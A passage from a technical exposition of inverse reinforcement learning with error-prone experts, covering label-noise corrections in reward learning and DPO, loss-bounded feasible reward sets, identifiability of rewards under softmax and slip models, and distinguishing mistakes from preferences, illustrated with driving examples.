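The corrections help a lot up to 50 km, but they don't prevent the sign from changing once the mistaken trip is longer than 99 km. A smaller λ wouldn't prevent it either, since λ also limits the influence of the 99 correct choices. With its prior, the earlier mixture with a 2% slip rate gives an estimate of about 6.0 for all four lengths. The L1 penalty's advantage is that its optimization problem is convex when the reward is linear in its weights, so the observer doesn't need to worry about bad starting points, which can trap EM.

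### What the recovery theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues prove that errors in the labels need not ruin the estimated reward. Their theorem covers one-step choices with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that at most s of the n labels need a correction, that no correction is larger than a constant C, and that the rewards add up to zero and have a limited size B. With high probability,

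(mean squared error in the Δ_i) + (mean squared error in the δ_i) ≤ K · (4s + C₀m) / n,

where m is the number of state-action pairs, C₀ is a constant, and K depends on B and C. With clean labels, the error in the reward also shrinks in proportion to m/n. The errors therefore make little difference to the rate as long as s is no larger than m, and the bound goes to zero whenever s grows more slowly than n.

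The theorem sets the L1 weight so that λ equals 1 on the per-label scale used above. The pull of a label under softmax is always below 1, so the cap never has any effect and every estimated correction is zero. The method is then the same as fitting softmax without corrections (within the limit on rewards). The guarantee is therefore about how much sparse corruption ordinary softmax fitting can tolerate, and it doesn't show that the corrections protect the reward.

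The bound is also of little use for datasets of realistic size. Its constant is K = 4(2 + eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ)², where b = √2·B + C. If b is 5, K is about 90,000, and with 170,000 labels a single corrupted one can add 2 to the bound. If a person answers at random on a fixed share of comparisons, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the amount of data, so s/n doesn't shrink and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error goes to zero.

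### Tests on robots and language models

The experiments do use the corrections. Bukharin and colleagues trained the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper on artificial labels with three kinds of error. In the first, labels followed softmax. In the second, the simulated judge gave more weight to the end of each clip. The third reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in reward, so it is closest to rare but serious blunders. Their method did better than the standard one in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, type of error and amount of error.

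The table shows the results for reversed labels, where 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. The shares of 12.5% and 25% follow from the formula the researchers used to choose how many labels to reverse.

| Share of labels reversed | HalfCheetah, standard → corrected | Ant, standard → corrected | Hopper, standard → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
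| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

The gains are fairly consistent but small next to the variation between runs, and neither method learns much when a quarter of the labels are reversed. Some of the largest gains are under softmax errors, which aren't sparse. On Ant, for example, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.85 at the middle noise level. This suggests that limiting the influence of every label helps whether or not the corrected labels are blunders. The researchers also chose their settings by how well the resulting robot performed, which an observer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do.

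They then added the corrections to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Llama-2 7B on human labels of dialogues and summaries, and another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the results on 800 prompts per task. For dialogue, the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's 59.9% of the time with ordinary DPO and 64.1% with the corrections. For summaries, the shares were 57.7% and 62.1%. With 800 prompts, each share has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the improvements are plausible but not certain. A simpler method that discarded suspicious labels and trained again reached 62.6% on summaries, but took twice the computation.

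The method gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain wrong labels, and Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that received corrections. But the percentages depend on λ, so they aren't estimates of how often people erred. A label gets a correction whenever its Δ_i is below log(1/λ − 1), so a smaller λ would produce more corrections from the same data and the same reward. If λ is below 0.5, some labels consistent with the reward also get one.

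### Limiting the total loss

An observer might know roughly how good an expert is without knowing how often the expert errs. A taxi company may be confident that its drivers lose no more than 5% of their possible earnings through bad routes. Economists have used a similar idea since Sydney Afriat. He assumed that a shopper wastes a fixed share of the budget on every purchase, and looked for the smallest share that made the purchases consistent.

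*Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations* (Melo, Lopes and Ferreira, 2010) studies which rewards remain possible when the observer sees a perturbed version of an optimal policy. The observer can limit the reward lost by such a policy using an identity that Kim and colleagues prove. It states that a policy's average loss per step is the sum of the gaps of its actions, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action (with later steps discounted). So if a driver slips on at most a share ε of steps, and no slip loses more than g, the average loss is at most εg. For example, a 1% slip rate and a largest gap of 1.1 give an average loss of at most 0.011. A low slip rate limits the loss only if g is also limited.

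Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, suppose that the observer sees one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver alongside test drivers and juniors. For each weaker expert i, the observer knows a limit ξ_i on how much value that expert loses from any starting state. In the simplest case the optimal expert takes action A₁, the weaker one takes A₂, and both then carry on identically. The optimal expert's choice shows that

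r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≥ 0,

and the weaker expert's known quality adds

r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ.

The second inequality limits the size of the gap, which optimal behaviour alone leaves open. Poiani and colleagues show that each weaker expert adds linear constraints on the gaps, but only for actions that the weaker expert takes and the optimal one doesn't. A weaker expert adds nothing if they behave just like the optimal one or if their limit is very loose. The most informative experts behave quite differently from the optimal one but lose little by it. According to their analysis, estimating the smaller set takes more data than ordinary IRL because the observer also has to estimate the weaker experts' behaviour.

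### One polytope without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert altogether. As described earlier, they keep only the rewards under which no demonstrator loses more than a stated limit. This set can be written with one extra unknown for each state, v(s):

1. v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)] for every state and action.
2. (1 − γ) · E[v(first state)] − (average reward of demonstrator k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

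The first condition makes v at least as large as the best achievable value in every state. The second then ensures that demonstrator k falls short of the best policy by at most ε_k per step on average, again with later steps discounted. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so the acceptable rewards form a single polytope. A linear program can search it without the observer having to decide which actions were mistakes.

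The record of 100 trips shows how much limiting the average loss differs from counting mistakes. Suppose the driver loses at most 0.1 per trip on average. If θ is positive, the 10 km trip is the only mistake. It loses 10θ, an average of 0.1θ over 100 trips, so θ can be at most 1. If θ is negative, the 99 short trips are mistakes, so θ can't be below about −0.1. Acceptable values run from about −0.1 to 1. Counting with a margin of 1 and one allowed mistake accepts every θ from 1 up to whatever limit the observer sets, so the two sets share only θ = 1.

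Because the interval includes θ = 0, a limit on loss allows constant rewards, just as an unrestricted count does. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring a margin on actions that no demonstrator takes, so that unseen behaviour can't look as good as what the demonstrators did. They also choose the acceptable reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. The demonstrators and the baseline do equally well under a constant reward, so this rule avoids constant rewards whenever a better choice exists.

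### Two ways to recover the right rewards

Kim and colleagues measure the error of their set of acceptable rewards as the largest loss of the truly optimal policy under any reward in the set. They scale rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. Both of their recovery guarantees assume that the stated limits are correct.

The first guarantee requires demonstrators who are close to optimal, alone or in combination. For any weighted mixture of demonstrators, the error is at most the mixture's average limit plus the distance between its state-action visits and those of the optimal policy. If a driver chooses once between two roads, takes the right one 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01, the distance is 0.02 and the error is at most 0.03. A mixture can be better than any of its members, for example if one driver knows the north of the city and another the south.

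The second guarantee needs demonstrators who together rule out every seriously wrong reward, though none of them has to be close to optimal. A reward is seriously wrong if its optimal policy loses more than some amount δ. For each such reward, there must be a right reward under which some demonstrator is less than δ below their limit. Switching from the right reward to the wrong one must also raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's. The demonstrator then exceeds their limit, which rules the wrong reward out. If these conditions hold for every seriously wrong reward, the error is at most δ, and finitely many demonstrators are enough under a slightly stronger version of the conditions. The limits have to be tight as well as correct, because a demonstrator far below their limit rules out very little.

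### How estimators that pool the data can fail

A maximum entropy estimator can remain badly wrong under the conditions of the first guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove this with the good driver from the last example and a number of bad drivers who always take the wrong road. Each bad driver has a limit of 1, the largest possible loss, so the limit rules out no rewards. No reward in the feasible set rates the wrong road more than about 0.01 above the right one, however many bad drivers there are. But maximum entropy adds up the evidence from all the drivers, and with β fixed at 1 for each of them, two bad drivers are enough to make it rate the wrong road 0.71 higher.

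The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the observer can tell from the limits which driver to trust. Kim and colleagues allow for this by letting the estimator set each driver's β according to the limit, and prove that enough bad drivers will still mislead it. It can take many, though. With β = 5 for the good driver and 0.1 for the bad ones, a preference of 0.5 for the wrong road requires 94 bad drivers. The proof also doesn't cover methods such as IRLEED, which estimate β from the data.

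Their counterexample for rankings has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two take it 5% of the time and otherwise take the second action, and the fourth always takes the third. The observer knows only that each of the first three demonstrators beats the fourth. In two of these three comparisons, the better demonstrator mostly takes the second action, so the estimator gives that action all the reward and the best action none. Also knowing that the best demonstrator beats one of the middling ones would be enough to put the best action first, so the example shows a problem with incomplete rankings more than with rankings in general.

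In the grid world with 20 portals, the feasible-set method did well when each demonstrator knew a single portal, as described earlier. Kim and colleagues also tested demonstrators of increasing skill, with the first knowing one portal, the second two, and so on up to an optimal expert who knew all 20. The feasible-set method's error fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all 20. The error for maximum entropy fell only from 0.594 to 0.330, because it fitted the 19 weaker demonstrators along with the expert.

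A test with a language model had a similar design. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. The researchers trained a small language model on these demonstrations and checked how often it scored a perfect answer above one with at most one error. Their method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% a constant reward would achieve, because most of what it learned to imitate was wrong. In both tests, the demonstrators made different systematic mistakes, which suits a method that combines their demonstrations. If every demonstrator had missed the same portal, the demonstrations would have given no evidence of its value.

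### Learning while the expert sometimes errs

A limit on total loss also works when choices arrive one at a time. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what an experienced physician chooses. The physician judges each treatment on d features, using fixed weights that the resident never sees. The resident's regret is the total amount by which the recommendations fall short of the physician's choices, measured by the physician's weights.

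The algorithm keeps an estimate of the weights and moves it towards the features of the physician's choice whenever that choice differs from the recommendation. It takes large steps in directions where it has learned little and small steps in directions tested on earlier patients. If the physician never errs, the total regret stays below a fixed multiple of d, even over infinitely many patients.

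Cai and colleagues then allow some of the physician's choices to be worse than the resident's recommendations. In the geometric form of the problem that they analyse, let C be the total size of these errors and R the largest possible length of the weight vector. The regret over the remaining rounds is at most

14dR + 6C.

The damage therefore grows in proportion to the errors, and no algorithm can avoid such growth entirely. A mistake counts towards C only if it is worse than the recommendation, so a physician's small slips do no harm while the resident is still a beginner.

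The algorithm needs an upper limit on C in advance, because it has to take smaller steps if the errors may be large. Retuning the steps alone can't remove this requirement, because the shrinking steps that keep the regret finite also limit how far the estimate can ever move. A long run of errors could push the estimate too far away to return, and the algorithm would then keep making bad recommendations even if the physician never erred again. Low regret also doesn't mean that the resident has found the physician's weights, as different weights may lead to the same choices.

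Here, a limit on the number of mistakes is a special case of a limit on total loss. The algorithm keeps each error smaller than √3·R, so at most k bad rounds add at most √3·kR to C. The same reasoning applies whenever no single mistake can cause a very large loss.

### One costly mistake or many cheap ones

On a map with both short and very long trips, counting mistakes and limiting their loss can favour opposite rewards. Suppose the driver takes the main road on 99 trips of 1 km and the back road on one trip of 200 km. The observer considers two rewards of equal size, one that favours the main road by 1 per kilometre and one that favours the back road by the same amount.

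| Reward | Number of mistakes | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the main road | 1 | 200 |
| Favours the back road | 99 | 99 |

The count favours the main road by a wide margin. If the observer instead knows that the driver lost no more than 150 in total, only the second reward is acceptable. The slack method and the L1 corrections also slightly favour the back road, while the mixture of softmax and slips favours the main road.

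The two methods can disagree like this only if the ratio of the largest mistake to the smallest is greater than the ratio between the two mistake counts. Here the ratios are 200 and 99. If no trip were longer than 50 km, one mistake could never lose more than 99 mistakes of 1 km each, and both methods would favour the main road.

The right answer depends on why the driver made the mistake. If a phone rang just before the turn, the mistake had no connection to the trip's length, and the 99 short trips are the better evidence. But a driver who barely thinks about a 1 km trip may plan a 200 km one carefully, and then the one long trip could reveal more about the driver's preferences than all the short ones.

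## How much of the reward random slips leave undetermined

A count of mistakes and a limit on the reward lost to them can conflict because the observer doesn't know why the driver erred. But many rewards still fit the driver's behaviour even if the observer has a correct model of the mistakes, including the value of β or the slip rate, knows the road network, and has unlimited records. If the driver chooses by softmax, one number per state remains unknown. If the driver makes uniform slips, the size of every positive gap also remains unknown.

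### What softmax choices reveal

With unlimited data, the observer knows the probability of every action. Under softmax, the odds of the best action a* against another action a are exp(β × gap), so

gap(s, a) = (1/β) · log( P(a* | s) / P(a | s) ).

Since the observer knows β, the choice frequencies give every gap in every state.

They don't give the Q-values themselves, because adding the same number to all the Q-values in a state changes no probabilities. Let V(s) be the Q-value of the best action in s. The observer can choose V freely, and each choice leads to exactly one average reward for each action:

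r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − gap(s, a).

This is the definition of the Q-value, rearranged. Switching to a different V adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on average, where Φ is the old V minus the new one. This change, called potential shaping, leaves optimal policies unchanged because the amount added for reaching a road is subtracted on the next step for leaving it.

If the reward may also depend on the next state, the expert's behavior leaves more of it undetermined. Suppose a turn leads to either a clear road or a traffic jam. Only the average reward of the turn affects the driver's choice, so raising the reward for the jam and lowering the reward for the clear road to compensate doesn't change that choice. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this S′-redistribution. It also allows any reward for a transition that never happens.

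Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward that leads to a given policy when the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then fits both:

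r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)].

Here v includes the entropy bonuses, so these rewards differ from those that plain softmax allows, but each state again has one free number. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 100 numbers, and the behaviour leaves 20 degrees of freedom.

Because the theorem covers every policy with positive probabilities, no behaviour in a single environment can contradict the model as long as the reward is unrestricted. The observer gets an exact gap for every action, whatever process really produced the choices. (The softmax fit to the 100 trips could look poor only because one number, θ, had to explain all of them.)

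### What uniform slips reveal

Under uniform slips, the probability of each action depends only on the slip rate and on whether the action is the best one. The observer already knows the slip rate, so they can learn only which action is best from the frequencies. The rewards that remain possible are those given by the formula above, with any V and any positive gap for each of the other actions. Skalse and Abate call a change from one such reward to another an optimality-preserving transformation. They report an earlier proof that these are exactly the changes that keep the same optimal policies in a given environment.

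If the driver spreads their choices evenly over equally good roads, the observer can see every best action. But if the driver always takes the same one of two equally good roads, the other road's gap may also be zero, so a constant reward again fits the behaviour.

Slips do help the observer learn the best action in more states. A perfect driver never leaves the optimal routes, so the records contain nothing about what they would do elsewhere. A slip puts the driver on some other road, and the next few turns show the best way to continue from there. Selten's trembles do the same in game theory, leading players to positions that perfect play would never reach. Over unlimited trips, the observer learns the best action on every road the driver can reach, but not how bad the wrong actions are.

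### A driver who chooses 950, 40 and 10 times

Suppose a driver makes 1,000 identical trips and can take one of three roads each time. The driver takes the main road 950 times, the back road 40 times and the coast road 10 times. This problem has one state and three actions, so the gaps are differences in reward.

Under softmax with β = 1, the back road has a gap of ln(950/40) ≈ 3.17 and the coast road a gap of ln(950/10) ≈ 4.55. Under the uniform-slip model, the observer learns only that the main road is best. The back road might be worse by 0.01 and the coast road by 1,000, or the other way round.

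The uniform-slip model also fits badly. With a slip rate of 7.5%, it correctly predicts 950 trips on the main road, but it predicts 25 on each of the other two. If slips were equally likely to lead to either of those two roads, 50 wrong turns would split 40–10 or more unevenly about once in 42,000 times. So the observer should reject uniform slips here.

Rejecting uniform slips doesn't establish softmax, however, because softmax would have fitted any three positive counts perfectly. It has two gaps to adjust and two independent frequencies to match. The driver might instead slip onto the back road four times as often as onto the coast road because the back road's exit is right beside the main road's. A slip model with these unequal odds also fits perfectly, and it still implies only that the main road is best.

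Softmax gives the observer more information because it assumes that errors depend on value. The gaps of 3.17 and 4.55 come from that assumption as much as from the 50 wrong turns, and they also depend on the particular formula. In the sparsemax model described earlier, the gap between the best action and another one the expert sometimes takes is λ times the difference in their probabilities, so the same record gives gaps of 0.91λ and 0.94λ. The coast road's gap is 44% larger than the back road's under softmax, but only 3% larger under sparsemax.

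An observer who knows the gaps can compare two imperfect policies. Suppose one replacement driver always takes the back road, and another tosses a coin between the main road and the coast road. With the softmax gaps, the first loses 3.17 per trip and the second loses 2.28 on average, so the second is better. With uniform slips, either could be better. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. The rewards that remain possible under softmax therefore all give the same order, while those that remain possible under uniform slips are only guaranteed to have the same best policies.

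### Using the reward after the roads change

What the slips leave undetermined matters little if the only aim is to repeat what the driver does on the same roads, because every remaining reward makes the same actions best. It matters once the roads change. If the city closes the main road, an observer using softmax predicts that the driver will choose the back road on 80% of trips, but an observer using uniform slips can't tell which of the remaining roads is better. A wrong guess loses reward equal to the difference between two unknown gaps, which could be any amount.

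Even the softmax observer can be wrong when the change affects where a road leads. In an earlier example, the ring road led onto a link road, the high street led onto a station road, and the ring road's Q-value was 1.1 higher. The table shows the true rewards from that example and another set that gives the same gap.

| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | −2 | −6.2 |
| Link road | −5 | −2 |
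| High street | −4 | −3.7 |
| Station road | −4 | −6 |
| Better route now | Ring road, by 1.1 | Ring road, by 1.1 |
| Better route after the roads switch | Ring road, by 2.9 | High street, by 6.1 |

In the last row, roadworks divert the ring road onto the station road and the high street onto the link road. Before the change, a softmax driver behaves the same under either reward, so the observer could not have learned which reward was right from any number of trips. Following the alternative reward after the change loses 2.9 per trip.

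The table gives each road a fixed reward, so the ring road's −6.2 still includes an adjustment for leading onto the link road, though the ring road no longer leads there. The potential shaping would have been harmless if the observer had updated it for the new roads, because its terms would still have cancelled.

### When slips depend on the gap

An observer who knows only that errors become rarer as the gap grows can infer from the 950–40–10 record that the back road is better than the coast road, but not by how much. If the observer knows exactly how the error rate depends on the gap, they can calculate each gap from its frequency, as with softmax.

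The mixture of softmax and slips is an important intermediate case. With the slip rate known, the observer can subtract ε/3 from the frequency of each road and apply the softmax formula to what is left. With β = 1, the 950–40–10 record gives:

| Slip rate | Gap of the back road | Gap of the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | 4.55 |
| 1% | 3.25 | 4.96 |
| 2% | 3.34 | 5.65 |
| 2.9% | 3.43 | 7.94 |
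| 3% | 3.44 | infinite |

In theory, then, the mixture determines the gaps as completely as softmax does, but estimating the largest gap requires knowing the slip rate very precisely. If that rate is 3%, slips account for all ten trips on the coast road, and the observer has no evidence that the driver would ever choose it deliberately. Estimates of smaller gaps are much more reliable, because most mistakes aren't slips when the gap is small.

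### Experts with different patience or different roads

A second expert with the same reward can resolve some of the remaining ambiguity. Let x be the reward of the ring road minus that of the high street, and y the reward of the link road minus that of the station road. On the original roads, the gap is x + γy. A driver with γ = 0.9 has a gap of 1.1. Suppose a less patient driver, with γ = 0.5, has a gap of 1.5. Then

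x + 0.9y = 1.1 and x + 0.5y = 1.5,

so y = −1 and x = 2. The alternative reward has x = −2.5 and y = 4, so the less patient driver would have preferred the high street by 0.5. The second driver's behaviour rules it out.

If the two drivers make uniform slips, the observer learns only that x + 0.9y and x + 0.5y are both positive. This also rules out the alternative reward, but it leaves others, such as x = 1 and y = 3, that wrongly favour the high street after the roads switch.

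Cao and colleagues proved that, in the entropy model, two different discount factors or sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues gave a test for whether they do. Each expert's behaviour gives a formula for the same reward, with its own unknown v. Setting the two formulas equal gives |A| × |S| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. There are always more equations than independent ones, so two environments can also produce behaviour that no reward explains, which would show that the model is wrong.

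When only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The observer subtracts the transition table of each action from that of one reference action and stacks the results. The stack must have rank |S| − 1. The example with two routes has four states (the junction, the link road, the station road and the station), so the rank must be 3. It is only 1, because only the junction offers a choice. The two drivers show how the roads compare at each stage of the trip, but not how a road at the first stage compares with one at the second. This missing comparison would matter if the city built a direct road to the station. Tiny errors in estimated transition probabilities can also change the rank, so the observer should be careful with them.

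An observer cannot recover some parts of the reward, no matter how many experts they watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else. A driver who hates rain gets wet on every route, so the dislike never affects a choice. The observer can still predict the driver's routes without knowing about the dislike, but cannot learn everything the driver values.

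For experts who reveal only their best actions, the strongest result comes from Amin and Singh. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and an observer who can design any environment and see the optimal policy in it. The observer can recover any non-constant reward, up to a positive scale and an added constant, from a small number of environments that grows only logarithmically. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

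An expert's best actions can reveal the size of a reward as well as the ranking of states. Suppose the expert's best state has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, and the expert can either stay in some middle state forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. The expert prefers the gamble if p is greater than the middle state's reward. If each new p halves the range of possible values, ten environments give the reward to within 0.001. Uniform slips don't prevent this, since with enough repetitions the observer can still see which option the expert prefers. In practice, though, an observer can rarely change the environment that many times.

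### Restricting the reward

Restricting the possible rewards can replace some of the extra environments. Suppose a driver cares only about time and fuel, and values a litre of fuel at a fixed number of minutes. If the driver burns an extra litre to save six minutes at one junction but not to save four at another, a litre is worth between four and six minutes. With uniform slips, enough junctions with different trade-offs can narrow this range as far as the observer likes, but the overall scale of the reward stays unknown. For the entropy model, Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for rewards built from features. If the test is passed and no combination of the features is constant, two experts determine the reward exactly, with no unknown constant.

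Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, which they call the anchor action. Kang traces this approach to a classical result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar from 2002. Suppose the anchor action a₀ always has a reward of zero. The formula for the entropy model then becomes

v(s) − γ · E[v(s′) | a₀] = −(1/β) · log π(a₀ | s).

There is one linear equation per state and, because γ is below 1, exactly one solution for v, which determines all the other rewards. An anchor determines much less under uniform slips. Suppose the main road in the 950–40–10 example has a reward of zero. Under softmax, the other roads then have rewards of −3.17 and −4.55. Under uniform slips, we know only that their rewards are negative.

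A deadline can also help. On the last step of a task the future no longer matters, so softmax choices directly reveal differences in immediate reward. If the reward is the same at every step, earlier choices then add information about where each action leads. If the reward can change over time, however, one number per state remains undetermined at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeping one reward for as long as it can explain the policy and then starting a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. The reward it finds is the true one only if the expert's reward changes that rarely.

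### Choosing where to watch the expert

When demonstrations are hard to collect, the observer has to choose which environments to collect them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for entropy-model experts that estimates how much each available environment would add to the existing data. The observer first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest estimate. Part of the error in a new environment shrinks with the number of demonstrations. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour there but in none of the available environments, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

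The researchers tested this on simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations in a varied set of ten environments, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 new ones. This loss was 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.196 when the observer cycled through all ten, and 0.136 with the active method. Skipping the initial phase reduced the loss to 0.126, but the guarantees don't cover that version.

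In a test with mazes, the method often chose ones where the expert couldn't reach any goal. An entropy-model expert moves at random in an open maze like this, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward. An expert who is perfect apart from slips could do anything there, because every action is equally good.

The method excludes deterministic experts, since it needs the randomness of the entropy model to identify the reward. Uniform slips don't remove this problem, because they make a deterministic expert's behaviour random without making it depend on the gaps. The researchers suggest approximating a deterministic expert with a very high inverse temperature, but their guarantees weaken as it rises. The reason can be seen in plain softmax with a gap of 1.1. With β = 1, a driver takes the high street on one trip in four, and a few hundred trips are enough to estimate the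 gap well. With β = 10, the driver takes it about once in 60,000 trips, and until that happens the observer can only put a lower limit on the gap.

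## Telling a mistake from a preference

Estimating even one gap requires some sign of which actions were mistakes. If a driver takes the main road on 99 trips and the back road on the hundredth, the inconsistency suggests that the last choice was a mistake. But if a driver leaves a roundabout at the same wrong exit every day, an observer can always conclude that the driver likes that exit.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a reward that supports this conclusion for any expert who always does the same thing in the same state. The reward is 1 for whatever the expert does in each state and 0 for anything else. With γ = 0.9, the expert collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Doing something else once and then returning to the usual behaviour gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The expert's usual action is therefore better than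 any alternative by 1 in every state. This meets the margin of 1 that excluded constant rewards from the search for the fewest mistakes.

No action is a mistake under this reward, so the assumption that mistakes are rare rules nothing out. The assumption begins to matter when the expert takes different actions in the same state, because the observer then has to conclude either that the expert is indifferent between them or that at least one is a mistake.

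It is easier to tell a mistake from a preference when the reward can't fit each choice separately. If a driver cares only about distance and takes the shorter road at 99 junctions but the longer road at one other, taking the longer road has to be a mistake, even if the driver passed each junction only once.

Changes in the environment can have the same effect. In an earlier example, roadworks closed a different road into town on each of three trips, and the driver's choices formed a cycle. If the driver's ranking of the roads stayed the same, at least one choice was a mistake. But if the observer lets the reward depend on the roadworks, the driver may prefer the high street to the ring road only on days when the back road is shut, in which case none of the choices has to be a mistake.

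### A simpler reward or fewer mistakes

The more flexible the reward function an observer allows, the fewer of the expert's choices count as mistakes. Suppose a driver passes 1,000 junctions once each and takes the longer of two roads at ten of them. At six of those ten, the shorter road has a toll, and no other road has one.

One way to compare explanations is to count the bits (yes-or-no answers) needed to write down the driver's choices under each one. Suppose each weight in the reward takes 10 bits. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten junctions out of 1,000, so listing the ten exceptions takes about 78 bits.

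| What the driver cares about | Bits for the reward | Mistakes | Bits to list the mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 | 10 | 78 | 88 |
| Distance and tolls | 20 | 4 | 35 | 55 |
| A separate preference at every junction | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Adding tolls to the reward takes 10 bits and saves 43, so the driver probably does avoid tolls. Adding a separate preference at every junction removes the last four mistakes, but takes far more bits than it saves.

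However, the observer could also keep distance and tolls in the reward and add a preference for the longer road at just those four junctions. Listing the four junctions takes 35 bits whether the list is part of the reward or a record of mistakes, so the total is still 55. Counting bits can show that the four choices are exceptions, but not whether they are mistakes or unusual preferences.

### How many junctions it takes to separate two rewards

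Suppose the observer has a short list of possible rewards and sees what a driver does at each of several junctions. The driver always takes the same action at a given junction. At up to k junctions, that action may be a mistake of any kind, and at the rest it is optimal under the true reward.

Two rewards from the list, R₁ and R₂, conflict at a junction if no action there is best under both. Let d be the number of junctions where they conflict. The observer can tell the two rewards apart, whatever the driver does, if and only if d is greater than 2k.

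To prove this, first suppose that d is greater than 2k. At each junction where the rewards conflict, the driver's action is a mistake under at least one of them. The mistakes under R₁ and R₂ therefore add up to at least d, which is more than 2k. So the driver makes more than k mistakes under at least one of the rewards, and the observer can reject that reward.

Now suppose that d is at most 2k. Split the junctions where the rewards conflict into two groups of at most k. Imagine a driver who takes a best action for R₁ in one group, a best action for R₂ in the other, and an action that is best under both rewards everywhere else. Each reward then needs at most k mistakes, all of them in the group where the driver follows the other reward. The observer can't reject either, however often the driver repeats the same choices. (Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. To repair any k wrong symbols,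 every two codewords must differ in more than 2k places.)

For example, let k = 1, so the driver makes at most one mistake, and suppose one reward favours short roads and the other favours roads without tolls. If the rewards conflict at two junctions, the driver might take the short toll road at one and the long free road at the other. That is one mistake under either reward, so both remain possible. If they conflict at three junctions, the driver must take the short road at least twice or the free road at least twice. Either way, the driver has made at least two mistakes under one of the rewards, so the observer can reject that reward.

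A constant reward never conflicts with another reward, so d is 0, and no behaviour can exclude it for any k.

The condition also limits how precisely the observer can measure a preference. Suppose there are ten junctions where a toll road saves 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 10 minutes, and the driver pays the toll only when it saves at least 5 minutes. If the driver never errs, avoiding the toll is worth between 4 and 5 minutes to them. If one choice may be a mistake, avoiding it could be worth anything from 3 to 6 minutes. Values of 3.5 and 5.5 lead to different choices only at the junctions that save 4 and 5 minutes, and with k = 1 the observer needs three such junctions to tell the two values apart.

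### A driver who errs 99% of the time

The limit k also stops the observer from treating most of the driver's choices as mistakes. Without such a limit, even opposite rewards can fit equally well. Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between two roads and takes the worse one with probability q. If the main road is better, the probability of 99 trips on the main road followed by one on the back road is

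(1 − q)⁹⁹ · q.

If the back road is better and the error rate is q′, the probability is

q′⁹⁹ · (1 − q′).

The two probabilities are equal when q′ = 1 − q. For example, the record has a probability of about 0.4% whether the driver prefers the main road and errs 1% of the time or prefers the back road and errs 99% of the time.

More trips can't distinguish the two explanations, because both give every possible record the same probability. Assuming that mistakes are rare does distinguish them, and so does the weaker assumption that q is below one half. The random-slip model already includes the weaker assumption, since a driver who slips on every trip still takes the better of two roads half the time. The softmax model includes it by requiring β to be positive. Without that requirement, reversing the signs of both β and the reward would leave every probability unchanged for a single choice.

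With more than two roads, changing the error rate isn't enough to make the reversed reward fit. Suppose a driver chose the main road 950 times, the back road 40 times and the coast road 10 times. If the coast road were the best and errors were uniform, the driver would have chosen the main and back roads about equally often. The reversed reward fits only if the observer assumes that the driver aims for the worst road.

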